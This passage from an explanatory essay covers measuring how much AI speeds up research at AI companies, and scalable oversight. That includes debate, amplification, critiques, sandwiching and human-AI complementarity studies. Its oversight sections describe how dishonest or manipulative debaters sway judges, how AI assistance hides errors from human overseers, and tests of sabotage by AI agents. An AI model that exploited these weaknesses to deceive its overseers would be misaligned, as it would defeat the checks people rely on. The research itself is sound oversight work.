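METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made working without AI less attractive.

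A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and four and a half with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10%.

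After METR assigned the tasks, some developers were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who used several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

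METR is now changing the design, and each option has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but might resemble their real work less. METR could also assign each developer to always use AI or never use it. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect.

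### Speed, value and code

The developer who held back the 20-hour tasks might never have done them without AI. In that case, AI didn't save 18 hours on each task, because the developer would otherwise have spent the time on something else. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times across METR's three questions about it. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project.

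One of the value questions defines an unaided baseline unusually well. It asks how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. An AI company could ask its staff this question even if none had worked without AI for years.

The answers may still be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or people who study productivity.

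METR (2026) also tried to estimate the missing baseline from records of people's work. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 sessions from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Compared with the time people actually spent, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only the work people gave to the agent. If such tasks used to fill half of someone's week and now take a thirteenth of the time, the whole week's work goes less than twice as fast.

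Counting code has a similar limit. Thomas Kwa of METR, who tried to infer researchers' uplift from Anthropic's code output, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and analysis as before. Even instant coding could then only double the output. If output more than doubles, either AI is speeding up the other work too or people are writing code they wouldn't have thought worth the effort before. Only the first is good evidence of faster research.

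### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The tasks are grouped by how long they would take a person, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
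| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are scores for AI alone, and estimating uplift from them requires knowing how much time people spend on the agents. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to give instructions for a three-hour task and check the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At the March success rate, delegating saves about 11 minutes per task on average. At the October rate, which is twice as high, it saves about 53 minutes, almost five times as much.

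The human effort in the first column is an estimate and, like METR's time horizons, depends on which tools the person is assumed to have. The same success rate is more impressive if the hours are for someone using AI. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, so if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the figures understate the improvement.

It is hard to tell from these percentages whether OpenAI has reached its High threshold. A mid-career research engineer would presumably succeed at more than a quarter of the tasks in OpenAI's weakest category, but couldn't work on dozens of tasks at once, as agents can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks agent use and its cost relative to human labor, the number of lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and an index of model capabilities. Of these, the index comes closest to what the acceleration thresholds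 describe. Use and spending can rise without research going any faster. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, while OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The best public estimate of the speed-up at one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would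 not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

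METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement gives nearly the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

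Anthropic's threshold of 2 requires total progress to double, but AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The figures to compare with it are therefore METR's 1.9 and its overall judgment of "about twice", not the figure of 1.7. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own position changed considerably during 2026:

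- In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, because it was small and its questions were too coarse.
- In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend. It attributed the gains to factors other than AI's help with research and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.
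- In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.
- In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

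METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because the margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording therefore presented an uncertain estimate as a definite answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

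Outsiders can't settle for themselves how much AI has contributed to the current acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. Even the published trend depends on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. An Anthropic system card for one of its Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

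### Estimating progress without AI

A company whose researchers all use AI can use its own past progress as a baseline. It measures how fast its models improved before AI contributed much, and assumes that this pace would have continued. METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 uses this method. AI was already helping somewhat by the end of that period, so the acceleration relative to a period entirely without AI may be larger than 1.9. The slowdown in METR's first trial suggests that AI helped little in early 2025, though the trial didn't include Anthropic's researchers.

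The company then has to allow for everything else that has changed. Suppose that its models used to gain 9-fold a year in effective computing, 3-fold from computing power and 3-fold from algorithms, and that they now gain 60-fold, which is about 1.9 times the old pace. If the company has also begun to increase its computing power fivefold each year, it would have expected a 15-fold gain without AI, so its progress is only 1.5 times as fast as expected. Anthropic's rule requires progress to be twice as fast by both comparisons. This company would therefore need a 225-fold gain (15 × 15), not just the 81-fold gain (9 × 9) that would double its old pace.

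The old pace might also have slowed without AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company without AI would have to keep adding researchers and computing power just to maintain its pace. Extending the old trend would then overestimate how fast research would have gone without AI, and so give AI too little credit.

A second estimate starts from the researchers instead of the models. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. In the simple model above, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. METR's trial gives good reason to discount such reports, but if the true multiple were six, progress would still be about 1.7 times as fast. The square root in the model makes the result less sensitive to exaggeration in the reports. The agreement with METR's measurement gives some support to both estimates,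 though it depends on assuming that labor and computing matter equally.

Staff who mainly write software may report their coding speed, which is weaker evidence about the rest of research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use coding uplift to forecast when AI could replace a company's software engineers. They prefer it to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, because nobody knows what length would be enough to replace the engineers. A company using a threshold for overall progress would also need to measure how much AI speeds up choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

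The most direct check would be to take AI away from some researchers, chosen at random, for a limited time. METR suggests something similar for future surveys, in which each respondent would have some chance of losing access for a month. The researchers without AI would get much less done. If AI makes people ten times as productive, 20 researchers who gave it up for a month would lose 18 researcher-months of work at their current pace. A large company could absorb that loss once or twice a year, and the result would be much better evidence than a survey.

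Even this experiment wouldn't recreate a company without AI. The 20 researchers would be faster than researchers at a company that had never had AI, because they would still use software AI had written and build on results colleagues got with its help. They might also be slower, because they were out of practice or because the code was too large for a person to follow unaided. The experiment would measure what those researchers lose when they give up AI today. To estimate what the whole company has gained since 2024, Anthropic would still need the trend from before AI mattered and a record of how much computing power and staff it has added since.

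## Can overseers with AI help judge the work of stronger systems?

As AI does more of the work at AI companies, people there have to judge results they could not have produced. Many models also learn from such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly, including answers with errors they missed.

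*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably on their own. Most of these methods give the overseer help from AI, so anyone assessing whether oversight is good enough has to decide whether to rate the overseer with or without that help.

The argument for counting an overseer's AI tools is that people can supervise a stronger system if they and their tools together catch its errors, even if they couldn't do so alone. Similarly, a client who wants correct accounts cares whether the audit finds the mistakes, not how well the auditor adds by hand. On this view, an AI could be far better than any unaided person and still be well supervised.

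*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its argument on two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Neither depends on whether the person could have found the answer alone. If the first rate is 10% and the second is 5%, one round of checking passes a false claim at most 15% of the time. If three rounds fail independently of one another, a false claim passes all three at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of the time. But if any false claim that passes the first round also passes the other two, the limit stays at 15%.

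### Amplification, debate and critique

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person breaks a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can rate such a design at a glance, and it might take ten years to see how well it works. Amplification would go like this:

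1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into a verdict.
4. The AI learns to give that verdict directly, without the steps in between.
5. The person starts again with copies of the improved AI, which can handle harder parts.

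At first the AI's answers are useless and the person does all the work. After that, the person and the AI together should always be slightly better than the AI alone, and the AI keeps learning to match the two of them.

Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of an AI can do better than one copy by itself. This comes close to requiring that the person improve the result in every round. Christiano and colleagues point out that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies and a person do only 10% better than one copy, the AI can still learn from them.

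They tested the method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. Errors can also build up. If a verdict depends on five smaller answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five are right only 77% of the time.

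*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a training method in which two AIs check each other's claims. The AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. The first debater proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

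A mathematical example shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose a debater gives a false total for the prime numbers among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. The judge can't count them all, so the opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves, which must add up to the total. At least one of these counts must also be false, so the opponent picks a half with a false count and asks for another split. After 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems this way, including many that the judge probably couldn't solve or check alone.

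Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a small test, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge. Given six random pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, the program identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and the program had no opinions about the answer beforehand. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true argument because it contradicts their beliefs, or fail to follow a technical one. They thought debate would work only if judges had some minimum ability, and they didn't know whether people have it.

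*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that the honest one can't efficiently find the false step. The prime-number debate avoids this because every false total splits into parts, at least one of which is false, but many real arguments can't be divided this way.

The third kind of help is a written critique. One model produces an answer, and another lists its possible flaws, attaching each comment to a passage. The person discards mistaken comments, adds any others and rates the answer. This works only if the critic reports the flaws that matter and the person can tell real flaws from invented ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people with AI critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, in about the same time. Better models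 may make the job harder, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, although they also become better critics.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can tell whether an overseer caught an AI's errors only if they know what the errors were. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to do this, now called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI is better than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. The ordinary people try to get correct results from the AI, using any method except help from the experts. The experts then grade the results, and researchers use their judgment as a substitute for the truth. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman AI, except that experts can still identify their mistakes.

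*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment at Anthropic. Participants answered exam questions on specialized subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the AI alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

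The result was encouraging, but it came from very few people. Each test had five participants and 100 questions, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each for doing too well without AI. In one test, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided while the others averaged 57%. In the other, the scores were 89% and 49%. Excluding them made sense because sandwiching requires people who lack the necessary skill, but it left only four people in each group. The researchers also used answer keys instead of experts.

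Another way to obtain known errors is to create them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of such code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

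Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. This benefit of adding human reviewers would not show up in a test that only counted bugs found.

Sandwiching works only as long as some experts are better than the AI. Once AI surpasses all experts, researchers can still test overseers by inserting errors, but only errors that people know how to make. An overseer who catches all of them may still miss the mistakes of a system that reasons in ways its overseers don't understand.

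### Debate before human judges

In the first experiments with human judges, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on reading questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debate did better in later experiments where the debaters could quote a text the judge hadn't read.

Two newer experiments tested judges who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 judges, split across five conditions, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser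 argues for one answer and is wrong about half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

A single adviser can talk a judge out of the right answer. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and about half of these judges ended up wrong. In debates, only 12% to 20% of judges who began with the right answer gave it up, depending on how confident they were. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is more like consultancy than debate, because nobody is there to object.

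The larger gain in the second experiment started from an accuracy below 50% on a two-way choice, because the researchers had made sure that about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Groups of judges who voted, with confident votes given more weight, were right 65.3% of the time.

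Carro and colleagues conclude that debate may be a good way for people to supervise AI but cast doubt on using weaker AI models as judges. That conclusion holds for improvement in accuracy, but the AI judges were much more accurate than the people. When the models were not told to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude's drop could be due to chance, and it still scored about 20 points higher than the human judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the researchers chose many of them for their mistaken beliefs. Still, a company choosing a judge would care more about its final accuracy than about how much it had improved.

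There is also direct evidence against relying on truth to have an advantage in debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a manipulative style of argument moved 369 judges' verdicts an average of 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### What people add to a better judge

If an AI is already the better judge, people can still help by deciding the cases that are hard for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

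The researchers then let people decide only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The gain over the whole set is the share of cases passed to people multiplied by their lead on them:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

Combining human judgments with the AI's raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%, which is about 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off based on what worked best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated.

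A 2026 study that went beyond fact-checking had much less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources to test specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reasoning about long texts and the detection of deception. Three to five people answered each question, from a pool of more than 420 recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its final one.

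The researchers dropped one set of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to work out when to trust people over the AI, and tested the result on the other 952. On these, the AI was 19 points ahead:

| Type of question | People (majority vote) | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agendas | 83.3% | 81.7% |
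| Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Fact-finding on the web | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Varied reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Xu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the people's answer and the AI's. One used the people's answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a cut-off, and another did so only if the people were also confident. A third used the people's answer whenever they were more confident than the AI. The best rules scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four more questions out of 952. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small an effect, so the true gain could easily be zero.

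One reason for the small gain is that people seldom knew what the AI didn't. They were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Combining this figure with the overall scores gives a rough picture of 100 typical questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 41 | 9 |
| People wrong | 28 | 22 |

Someone who always knew which answer to use would get about 78 right. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of this possible gain because they had no good way to find the nine questions where people could help. When only the person or only the AI was right, the AI was right about three times in four, so the best rules kept its answer on nearly every question.

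The AI's confidence was a poor guide because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, where people did relatively well, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the hidden-agenda questions, people noticed attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. In the sabotage test, people recognized warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI found sabotage concealed in routine operations. Despite these different strengths, the rules could not determine which one to trust.

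This also explains much of the difference from the fact-checking study. In that study, by Jain and colleagues, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people were almost 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. In the broader study, people were less accurate than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident.

Xu and colleagues then tried helping people with 191 of these low-confidence questions, and used 122 of them for the final test. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But they gained 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the second gain could be due to chance. They often chose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Most of the improvement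 therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct answers, which adds nothing to what the AI could do alone.

For other participants, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about and left the rest, about a fifth, to people. This resembles amplification, except that the AI did the splitting. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the long stories and by 10 on fact-finding, but fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science.

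The method scored zero on all three deception tests. The AI had divided up the subject of each conversation instead of the question about it. If a chatbot was giving gardening advice, for example, people got questions about gardening and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Amplification depends on the answers to the parts together answering the original question, and here they didn't. A person splitting the questions might have avoided this mistake, but the study didn't test that.

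The participants were members of the public. Experts would surely have done better on the science questions, and a company checking AI research can use its own researchers. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors for anyone to correct. The study is best read as evidence about ordinary raters and simple ways of combining answers, not about the most that assisted experts can do.

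### Help that hides errors

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), points to a more serious problem. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to safety, this time deliberately choosing tasks that were hard for AI. Unaided people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Rishub Jain led this study and helped lead the previous two, so the three are not fully independent.

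When people could see three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed. But they were right on far fewer of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. In approximate numbers of questions:

| | Right where Sonnet was wrong | Right where Sonnet was right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 500 | 1,970 | 2,470 |
| People shown three answers | 280 | 2,160 | 2,440 |

An overseer is useful when the AI is wrong, since nobody needs help with the answers that the AI already has right. On the questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell by more than 40% with help, although overall accuracy fell by only about 1%. A tester who reported only overall accuracy would have concluded that the help was harmless. Splitting questions into parts, this time with Google's Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but made people less likely to be right where the model was wrong.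 On one test, people working alone recognized 89.7% of unsafe plans by AI agents, but people with the two kinds of help recognized only 81.2% and 84.9%.

Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove that the help caused these changes. On some factual questions, the assistant couldn't search the web while the model under test could, which probably made the help worse. Even so, the pattern matches the two earlier studies. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were more often wrong when the AI was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people still had to reach their own conclusion.

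*Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe that a system knows more than they do, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's might reduce this, but the doctors in an experiment described earlier did better when ChatGPT went first.

Using a different AI as the checker removes the human tendency to defer, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors went together on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always coincide. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 for a model and unaided people. If two checks each miss a share *m* of errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

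*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

With the 15% failure rate from the start of this section, the result is:

| Two checks | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 2.3% |
| An AI and an unaided person | 0.41 | 7.5% |
| Two different AIs | 0.60 | 9.9% |

A person is therefore a better second check than another AI of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep some human judgments free of AI help. But the second check helps much less than it would if the person's and the AI's errors were independent, because some questions are hard for both.

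The help that overseers need also changes over time. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practiced raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. A company that tested its overseers once and kept the same tools could make their judgments worse, even if they didn't lose unaided skill as some doctors may have.

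### How many errors can get through?

An overseer with AI may be much better than one without it and still not be good enough. Suppose that an AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's software, and 1% of them contain a serious error. An unaided reviewer catches 40 of the 100 errors and an assisted one catches 80. If the company can tolerate only one serious error, the assisted reviewer is twice as good as the unaided one but lets through 20 times too many. In general, if *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate and *T* the number of errors that the company can tolerate, the overseer has to catch at least this share:

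1 − *T* / (*N* × *e*)

In this example, the reviewer needs to catch 99% of the errors. If a better AI made only a tenth as many errors, the reviewer would need to catch 90%. But if the company then used that AI for ten times as many changes, the reviewer would again need to catch 99%, and the AI's remaining errors might be harder to find.

False alarms matter too. If the assisted reviewer also rejects 5% of the 9,900 good changes, there will be 495 false alarms and 80 real ones. Programmers may stop taking alarms seriously if six out of seven are false. CriticGPT's human partners were useful because they reduced false alarms, even though they found few extra bugs.

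None of the experiments came close to a 99% catch rate, although most used difficult questions and ordinary people. Relying only on confident overseers doesn't solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, only 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and a quarter of those were wrong.

An oversight method that works on a company's current model may not work on its next one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games in 2025 and found that the success rate in every game fell as the overseen system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. A claim that assisted oversight is adequate should therefore specify the system under review as well as the overseer's tools.

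### What the EU's oversight rule assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen applicants for jobs or loans. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it.

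The article explicitly mentions suitable interface tools, so overseers don't have to work unaided, and the person and the tools could be rated together. But it assumes that a person with the right information and authority can recognize a bad output. The power to overrule an AI is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

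It also requires overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading and its verdict wrong, but many still made errors by following it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This second check is sensible, but its value depends on how independent the two people are. If both see the same high-confidence match from the same AI, they may well make the same mistake.

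The article does not prevent a company from using the same model to make a decision and to explain it to the overseer. That arrangement is close to consultancy, which did not improve judges' accuracy in either debate experiment. A company could test its own version by adding known errors to the system's output, as OpenAI did with code. It could then count how many errors the overseers catch with the tools they actually use, and how many good decisions they reverse.
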